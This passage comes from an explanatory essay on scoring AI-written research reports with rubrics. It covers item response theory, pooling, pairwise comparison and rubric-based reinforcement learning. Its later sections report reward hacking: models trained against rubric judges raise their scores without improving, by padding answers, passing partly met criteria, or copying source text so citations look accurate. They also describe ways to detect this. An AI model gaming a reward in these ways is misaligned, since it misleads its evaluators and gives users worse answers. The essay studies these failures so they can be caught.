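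GAMUT also penalizes a false statement more than an omission. A requirement scores 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 if the answer omits it, and −2 if the answer contradicts it. A contradicted requirement also counts twice in the denominator. An answer that meets eight of ten equally important requirements and omits the other two scores 0.8. If it contradicts those two instead, it scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33. JADE's evidence score lacks this ordering, in which an omission scores lower than a correct answer but higher than a mistake.

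All of these methods measure recall against a list that comes from outside the answer. They reward completeness fairly because they reintroduce a fixed rubric, but they can't penalize a report for omitting something that isn't on the list. If none of the retrieved documents mentions lids, a report loses no points for ignoring lids. Measuring recall also doesn't make the remaining report-specific questions equally hard.

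### Measuring how hard each question is

Exam designers have a way to compare people who answer different questions. In an adaptive test, a computer gives harder questions to people who are doing well. The results are still comparable because the designers tried every question on other people first and know how hard it is. They rely on item response theory (IRT), which models the chance that a person gets a question right. For a report and a yes/no criterion, a common version is:

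P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the quality of the report, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. Suppose two reports both have a quality of 0, and every criterion has a discrimination of 1. One report faces criteria of difficulty −1 and passes 73 per cent of them on average, while the other faces criteria of difficulty 1 and passes 27 per cent. IRT would estimate that the two reports are equally good, despite the gap in their raw scores.

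A criterion that a model has just written has no measured difficulty. If Report A fails a question that no other report has faced, the report may be weak or the question may be hard, and one verdict can't distinguish the two.

Exam designers often connect different versions of a test with anchor items, which are questions that everyone answers. JADE's query checklist could serve this purpose if every report faced the same one. The anchors would give an estimate of Report A's quality, but the verdict on a new question would have almost no effect on that estimate until other reports faced the question too. With only Report A's verdict, IRT could fit a pass by setting the question's difficulty low or a failure by setting it high.

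Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained a network to estimate a criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the task and the criterion. Its difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the difficulty measured from actual verdicts, so the wording is a useful but imprecise guide to difficulty.

Even rough estimates helped them predict verdicts. They hid one verdict on a response, predicted it from the others, and measured how often an actual pass got a higher predicted chance of passing than an actual failure. This happened 69.3 per cent of the time when they used the average of the response's other verdicts, and 79.5 per cent with IRT. The improvement came from knowing which criteria were hard. When they looked at one criterion at a time, IRT was no better than the simple average at predicting which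 responses would pass.

IRT also assumes that all the criteria measure a single kind of quality, and that verdicts are independent of one another once the model accounts for that quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality explained most of the overlap between verdicts, but criteria with similar wording still tended to pass or fail together. JADE's design makes this dependence stronger, because a single false fact can lose a report all the marks for every question that depends on it. IRT would count those failures as separate evidence that the report is bad.

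A buyer might also object to the weights. IRT gives more weight to criteria that separate strong reports from weak ones, regardless of how important those criteria are. If good and bad reports were equally likely to overlook the lid, the lid criterion would have a discrimination close to zero and would barely affect the score.

An evaluator could avoid writing new criteria for each report by building a large bank of questions, measuring their difficulty on old reports, and picking the most informative ones for each new report. Yazdani and colleagues tested part of this idea. At each step, their system chose the criterion that should reveal the most about a group of responses. It could skip 21 per cent of the criteria and still produce relative scores with an average correlation of 0.95 to those from the full rubric. Random choice could skip only 10 per cent. But every response in a group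 was graded on the same criteria, so the test didn't show that scores stay comparable when the criteria differ.

Other uses of IRT don't fill this gap. Choi and colleagues used it in their study of reworded instructions to measure how consistent a judge was, not how hard new criteria were.

### Asking every report about every failure

People who evaluate search engines face a similar problem, because they can't read every document in a large collection. They often use pooling, in which assessors grade the documents that the competing systems found and apply those grades to every system. Similarly, whenever a grader found a new kind of mistake in one report, it could add a criterion and check every other report for that mistake.

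Suppose the grader has already added a criterion about the lid to the original three. Under these four criteria, Report A, with its untested lid, scores 0.67 and Report B scores 0.89. A new Report C meets all four and scores 1, but it counts the delivery charge twice. The grader adds a criterion of weight 3 on whether the total includes delivery exactly once, and checks all three reports against it.

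| Report | Before the new criterion | After the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/9 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| B | 8/9 = 0.89 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| C | 9/9 = 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Report C drops from first place to a tie for last. The scores for Reports A and B also change, although nobody has edited either report. Anyone who publishes such scores would have to say which version of the pool they come from.

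If ten reports each contribute five new criteria, applying every criterion to every report takes 500 verdicts, compared with 50 if each report faces only its own. Some criteria also need rewording before they can apply to other reports. For example, asking whether "the five factories in the table" accept the minimum orders makes no sense for Report B, which recommends a single importer. A more general question would be whether the recommended supplier will accept an order of the size the report suggests. The grader also has to merge duplicates, or a mistake that it describes in four ways will count four times.

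Search evaluations can also underrate systems that are tested after the grading is finished. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reused grades that assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had given to search results in 2019 and 2020. The assessors had read only passages that systems found at the time, and the standard measure treats any ungraded passage as irrelevant. Ungraded passages took up 8.9 per cent of the top ten places for a newer system, zerank-2, compared with 3.7 to 5.4 per cent for nine systems ranked above it. Part of zerank-2's low ranking therefore came from counting ungraded passages as irrelevant.

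With pooled failures, the error would usually favour new systems. Search evaluation counts an unread passage against the system, but a mistake that no grader has found doesn't lower a report's score. A new system with an unfamiliar weakness would therefore score too high until a grader noticed the weakness.

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe two approaches similar to pooling: basing criteria on past failures, and choosing criteria that separate competing responses. RubricCraft also finds gaps by comparing several attempts, but then freezes the rubric. Pooling would keep adding criteria as new reports arrived, though it too could miss a mistake that every report made.

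### Comparing the reports with each other

An evaluator can also give up on scoring each report separately and have a judge choose the better of two. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into one scale. Each report has a strength, θ, and the chance that report i beats report j is:

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If Report B's strength is 0.7 higher than Report A's, the model predicts that B will win about two out of three comparisons. The judge doesn't need a list of criteria, and it can consider different things for different pairs.

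*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer at each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three answers in pairs. The 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons. GPT-5.4 then repeated the scoring and comparisons.

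| | Lawyers, comparing | Lawyers, rubric | GPT-5.4, comparing | GPT-5.4, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.421 | −0.250 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 42.7% |

The lawyers recovered the intended order almost perfectly when making comparisons, but hardly at all when scoring with the rubric. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, versus 4.7 minutes with the rubric.

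A single lawyer's comparison of two reports is much less reliable than the correlation of 0.908 suggests. Lawyers chose the intended answer only about two thirds of the time. But each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, and if each judgement is independent and has a 67 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time.

Length may explain much of the result. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so a judge could have identified it almost every time by counting words. To check this, Yang and colleagues asked some of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, keeping the excellent answer but having the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, length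 accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance. Longer legal answers may deserve some of that advantage because they often cover more issues. Rewriting an answer may also change its quality.

Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap. Answers of different quality tied in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. For GPT-5.4, deductions for faults also cancelled out the extra points that better answers had earned. When Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, its rubric scores came much closer to the intended order.

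*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, similarly criticizes the instructions for raising or lowering all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss, a difference that rubrics detect well. It also cites a study of US law exams in which a judge that compared answers using the rubric did as well as one that scored them separately. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that comparison can work without shared criteria, but weak evidence that it beats a well-made rubric.

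Comparison also gives less information. If Report B beats Report A, the buyer doesn't learn that the lid was the reason. Asking for reasons helps. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese benchmark in which people compare reports on general topics without knowing which system wrote them, rate them on four qualities, and explain their choice. For law and finance, the benchmark uses expert-written rubrics, partly because human comparisons are too slow and expensive for developers who need frequent results.

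A Bradley-Terry strength has no absolute meaning either. Adding 10 to every strength leaves all the predictions the same, so the top-ranked report may only be the best of a bad set. And if the judge's criteria change from pair to pair, its choices may not fit on one scale. Suppose report A beats B on price, B beats C on safety, and C beats A on the quality of its argument. The model then gives all three the same strength, even if the judge had a clear preference each time.

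Schmidt and colleagues combined comparison with anchor items to give the results an absolute meaning. For each search query, an LLM judge compared passages with one another, which put them in order. The judge also checked every passage against the same five yes/no criteria, which ranged from whether it was on topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. IRT used the answers to adjust the strengths for each query:

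Calibrated score = τ × strength + α

Changing α moves the scores of all passages for a query up or down, and changing τ stretches or shrinks the gaps between them. After this adjustment, passages with the same score on different queries have the same chance of meeting each of the five criteria. The rank correlation between a query's average score and its average grade from human annotators rose from 0.538 to 0.795. In a separate test of 15 alternative rubrics, the choice of criteria made little difference. Clear differences between two systems reversed only when the rubric ignored the query or consisted entirely of very easy or very hard criteria.

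The adjustment never changes the order within a query, so the anchors can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong passage. The human annotators also answered questions much like the five criteria, which would make agreement more likely, and nobody checked whether the passages were true. But the method does what JADE needs, because it lets the judge weigh different things in each comparison and uses a few shared questions to keep the results on a common scale. An evaluator could use landed cost and safety testing as anchors for reports about tumblers, and more general questions to compare reports on different subjects.

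### Keeping the findings out of the score

The simplest solution is to publish both a score, based on fixed criteria that apply to every report, and a separate list of what the grader found in this particular report. Report A would get its original score of 1, with a note that nobody had tested the lid. Report B would get 0.83, perhaps with a note that the grader couldn't confirm a price the importer had quoted by email. The scores would be comparable, and the buyer would still find out about the lid.

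JADE already produces everything this requires, but leaving the report-specific layer out of the score would probably make the ranking of reports less accurate. In Lin and colleagues' tests, that layer added little to the agreement with experts' scores but more to the agreement with their ranking.

If report-specific findings are left out of the score, the score can still put the wrong report first. A buyer with two reports can read the findings and choose the better one, but someone comparing 20 systems on 100 tasks has 2,000 lists of findings to read and will probably look only at the scores. Counting the findings wouldn't help, because the count would be another score, and a longer report gives the grader more to find fault with. An evaluator could disqualify any report with a dangerous enough mistake, but would then need a rule for which mistakes qualify, and that rule would have to apply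 to every report.

An empty list of findings doesn't prove that a report is sound, because the grader may have missed a problem that it might find on another run. Mistakes in the list are still easier to tolerate than mistakes in a score, because a reader can check each finding and ignore the wrong ones.

Some evaluations already keep different kinds of result separate. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), for instance, assesses how much of the subject a report covers, whether evidence supports its claims, and how well it presents them. It uses the same ten questions about presentation for every report. But all three results are scores, not findings a reader has to interpret.

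### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on criteria that a model wrote for a single report. IRT comes closest, since Yazdani and colleagues applied it to task-specific criteria, including a set that a model had generated from reference answers, but each criterion was used to grade several responses. Pooling comes from search evaluation, and nobody seems to have tried adding each new report's failures to a rubric and regrading all the other reports against it.

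OpenRS has a model write new criteria for every pair it compares, and the model's choices often match people's. The tests judged each pair separately, so they don't show whether choices based on changing criteria fit on a single Bradley-Terry scale. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that shared criteria could also calibrate comparisons of chatbots, but they tested the method only on search results. *SoK* describes a related idea, which is to compare legal answers with fixed reference points and give a reason for each criterion, but says it is untested. Publishing findings beside a score needs no new statistics, but someone would have to test whether readers who see both choose better reports.

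## What changes when a system is trained against the criteria?

Developers use rubrics to grade finished reports and also to train the systems that write them. In training, the system writes several responses to one request, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. Over thousands of rounds, the system learns to do whatever raises the reward, including things the rubric's writers never intended.

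When a system is trained against a fixed rubric, most of its responses may eventually pass, and some may pass without being any better. Changing the criteria during training can keep the reward useful, but a rising score may then only mean that the criteria have become easier.

### When every response passes

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same request:

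Advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

Here R is the reward, and training favours responses with a positive advantage. Suppose a system writes eight draft reports on tumblers and all of them meet the original three criteria. Every draft scores 1, so no draft has a positive advantage and the system learns nothing, even if it never checked the lid.

If a share v of the drafts meets a yes/no criterion, the variance of the verdicts is v(1 − v). That is 0.25 when half the drafts pass, about 0.11 when one or seven out of eight pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. As a system improves, more of its drafts pass the broad criteria, and the remaining differences are often in details the rubric doesn't mention. A criterion that every draft meets is still worth keeping as a safeguard, because it affects training again if the system gets worse.

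### Scoring higher without improving

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models then regraded the responses on the same rubrics. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the reward rose sharply, but the three models' scores rose much less and then levelled off.

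The researchers looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In the medical runs with GPT-4o mini, all three panel members rejected a growing share of these, from 39 to 65 per cent. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake was passing a response that met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might pass a tumbler report that covers only the body when the criterion asks about the body and the lid.

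A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Gupta and colleagues' theorem shows only that every fixed rubric misses some kind of quality, but training can make a system worse on a kind that people care about.

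*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage in medicine to adding up points across criteria. On the tumbler rubric, a report without a certificate loses 3 points but can make them up by estimating shipping and comparing suppliers. The researchers tested this incentive before training any model, by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

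They then trained Qwen3-4B on this kind of reward, and its answers became four times as long. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the benchmark's shared consensus criteria, which weren't used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed a criterion against burying the referral in too much text.

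As a remedy, the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if a response met every criterion in a group and avoided a named failure. This raised the consensus score to 36.8 and the case-specific score to 35.0, but the consensus score was still far below the untrained model's. The harm varied by domain. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue.

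### Criteria that change with the system

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) trained a small research system with "evolving rubrics". Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes criteria based on what it finds. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training.

During training, the system writes eight responses to a question. Another model reads them all, along with their search records and the existing criteria, and proposes one to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are enough. Positive criteria reward strengths or useful information that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative criteria penalise common faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. The judge applies the same criteria to all eight responses.

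To keep the list short, the procedure drops any added criterion on which all eight responses score the same, then keeps the five whose scores have the largest standard deviations. The table shows how this might work for eight tumbler drafts if the procedure kept only two added criteria.

| Added criterion | Drafts that pass | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares at least three suppliers | 8 of 8 | 0 | Dropped |
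| Checks safety tests for the lid | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Includes import duty | 6 of 8 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Avoids recommending a factory that has closed | 7 of 8 | 0.33 | Dropped |

The rule doesn't consider how important each criterion is. Recommending a closed factory is a worse mistake than leaving out import duty, but only one draft recommended one. If all eight drafts had ignored the lid, the rule would have dropped that criterion too. The system couldn't have learned anything from it at that point, but the model would have to propose it again once the system began to check lids in some drafts.

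Shao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of an evolving rubric with a training run on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. At first, the only criterion was whether the response mentioned the first paper on the technique. Some responses unexpectedly contained irrelevant Python code. The rubric then gained a penalty for such code, and responses containing it became less common.

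### How much did evolving rubrics help?

Shao and colleagues first compared three kinds of static rubric over 500 training steps. The starting model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. Training raised this to 54.8 with the same general rubric for every question, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on a web search.

They then compared search-based criteria alone with the full method. Evolving rubrics raised the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Judge noise probably doesn't explain this, because grading the same long responses twice changed benchmark averages by less than 0.3 points. But a second training run of each kind might have given a different gap.

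The final system averaged 65.6 after 4,000 steps, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Static criteria might have produced much of that improvement too. Evolving rubrics therefore seem to help modestly, and the initial criteria remained available throughout.

The reward is a poor measure of progress when the criteria keep changing. It may rise only because the later criteria are easier, and dropping criteria that every response meets can keep it flat while the system improves. Shao and colleagues also tracked the reward from the initial criteria alone, which is easier to compare over time.

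The reward also fell when the team ran out of credit for its search service, and jumped after a restart around step 2,000. A version that skipped an earlier stage of training on example responses earned a higher reward than the version that included it, but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that the systems may have learned to produce what the training judge scored highly, or that the benchmarks' rubrics covered different points from those rewarded in training.

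### Training the criteria writer too

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (July 2026) also trains the model that writes the criteria. That model reads eight responses to a prompt and writes weighted yes/no criteria, which a separate judge applies to all eight. The model bases its criteria on the responses being compared, as does OpenRS, which writes criteria for each pair. Training alternates between the criteria writer and the system that writes the responses.

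Part of the criteria writer's reward is the weighted average of v(1 − v), so it gains by writing criteria that split the group:

Separation reward = Σ(wₘ × vₘ(1 − vₘ)) / Σwₘ

Here wₘ is the weight of criterion m and vₘ is the share of responses that pass it. This reward can be the same for a good criterion and its opposite. If half the responses check the lid, "checks the lid" and "ignores the lid" both earn 0.25. The researchers therefore also apply the criteria to seven older responses whose order of quality is known, and reward the writer when the scores match that order.

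The criteria writer averaged 58.1 per cent accuracy on six tests of judging when trained with both rewards, 56.9 with separation alone and 52.7 with the known rankings alone. Separation helped more than the known rankings, even though it could have rewarded the wrong things.

The researchers then used the trained criteria writer to train Qwen3-8B, and compared this with training on static criteria that a much larger model had written from the prompts alone.

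| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Static criteria | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric did better on all four benchmarks, and again when GPT-4.1 replaced the original judge. However, its criteria writer had the advantages of seeing the responses and having trained on ranked examples, and the table doesn't separate their effects. A further experiment gives more direct evidence for updating the criteria writer. After one round of training, the system improved more with a writer trained on its latest responses than with the previous writer.

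WeChat's search service now uses a model trained this way for all its AI answers. In a live test against the previous model, people searched more, spent more time on the service and showed more positive behaviour, though the researchers didn't publish the figures. More searches could mean people liked the answers or needed to search again. The test also didn't compare changing criteria with static ones.

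### The mistake that only one report makes

DynamicRubric instructs the criteria writer not to focus on a very specific mistake found in only one or two responses, unless it reflects a broader weakness. This makes sense for training, because the system learns little from a criterion that only one response fails. It also keeps the criteria from becoming a list of odd details.

But an unusual mistake can matter most to a buyer. Suppose each report has a one in 20 chance of misreading a test report as Report A did, independently of the others. In a group of eight, there is about a 66 per cent chance that none makes the mistake, a 33 per cent chance that one or two do, and a less than 1 per cent chance that three or more do. The criteria writer would therefore rarely see enough examples to treat it as a common fault, although it could still write a broader criterion about whether evidence covers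 the whole product.

JADE adapts to a single report, while DR Tulu and DynamicRubric adapt to groups of responses. The results from those two support reading responses before writing criteria, but provide little evidence on whether each report should have its own criteria.

### Strengthening a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests a rubric for weaknesses before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but still does the task badly. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three in a row without an accepted change. The final rubric then stays fixed.

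Report A could serve as such a response, because it scored 1 on the original criteria even though the lid was untested. An evaluator who noticed this before training could add a criterion about the lid before the system had a chance to exploit the gap.

On nine sets of paired responses, grading with the strengthened rubrics identified the better response 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Describing possible flaws without writing a flawed response gave only 71.7 per cent.

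Yang and colleagues also trained three models with the rubrics. Their method, RubricArmor, gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, but it never beat the next best method by more than 1.6 points. They compared it only with other rubrics written before training, so it isn't clear whether criteria that change during training would do better. A strengthened rubric keeps the reward's meaning constant, but it can cover only the weaknesses that the attacking model finds. A mistake by the model that confirms flaws can also add a bad criterion.

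### Changing criteria for training, fixed criteria for testing

All three teams measured progress on benchmarks that stayed fixed while the system changed. This is sensible because benchmarks are used to compare different systems, often months apart, and so need the same criteria each time. Training criteria are used only to compare a few responses to one request at one moment, so changing them later does little harm.

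The test is more convincing if its judge also differs from the one used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the scores that the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family give the same responses to unfamiliar tasks, and treats the gap as a sign of exploitation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to see when a system began to exploit them.

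DR Tulu met this condition only in part. On ResearchQA, one of its four benchmarks, the judge was GPT-4.1 mini, which had also supplied the training rewards. But the system's score also rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, a scientific literature benchmark judged by a Google model. A preference peculiar to GPT-4.1 mini is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

A different judge doesn't help if the benchmark rewards the same bad habits as the training criteria. Someone who looked only at HealthBench's case-specific score would have thought the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had worked. The consensus criteria revealed the problem because they tested for different things. A fixed benchmark should therefore include some criteria unlike those used in training, and a comparison without any rubric can be another check.

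Developers can also train for a fixed benchmark without using it as a reward. Shao and colleagues tracked results on three of their four benchmarks over thousands of training steps. If developers use such results to choose settings or decide when to stop, the final score will partly reflect those choices. A benchmark that nobody looks at until the end would avoid this.

Criteria written for new failures found in training aren't automatically added to the benchmark either. The penalty for irrelevant code, for example, applied only to the system in training. Developers would have to add such criteria to a new version of the benchmark and regrade older systems.

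Neither set of criteria helps a buyer reading Report A much. The training criteria may have made such mistakes rarer, and the benchmark may show that the system usually writes good reports, but someone still has to open this factory's test report and check whether it mentions the lid.
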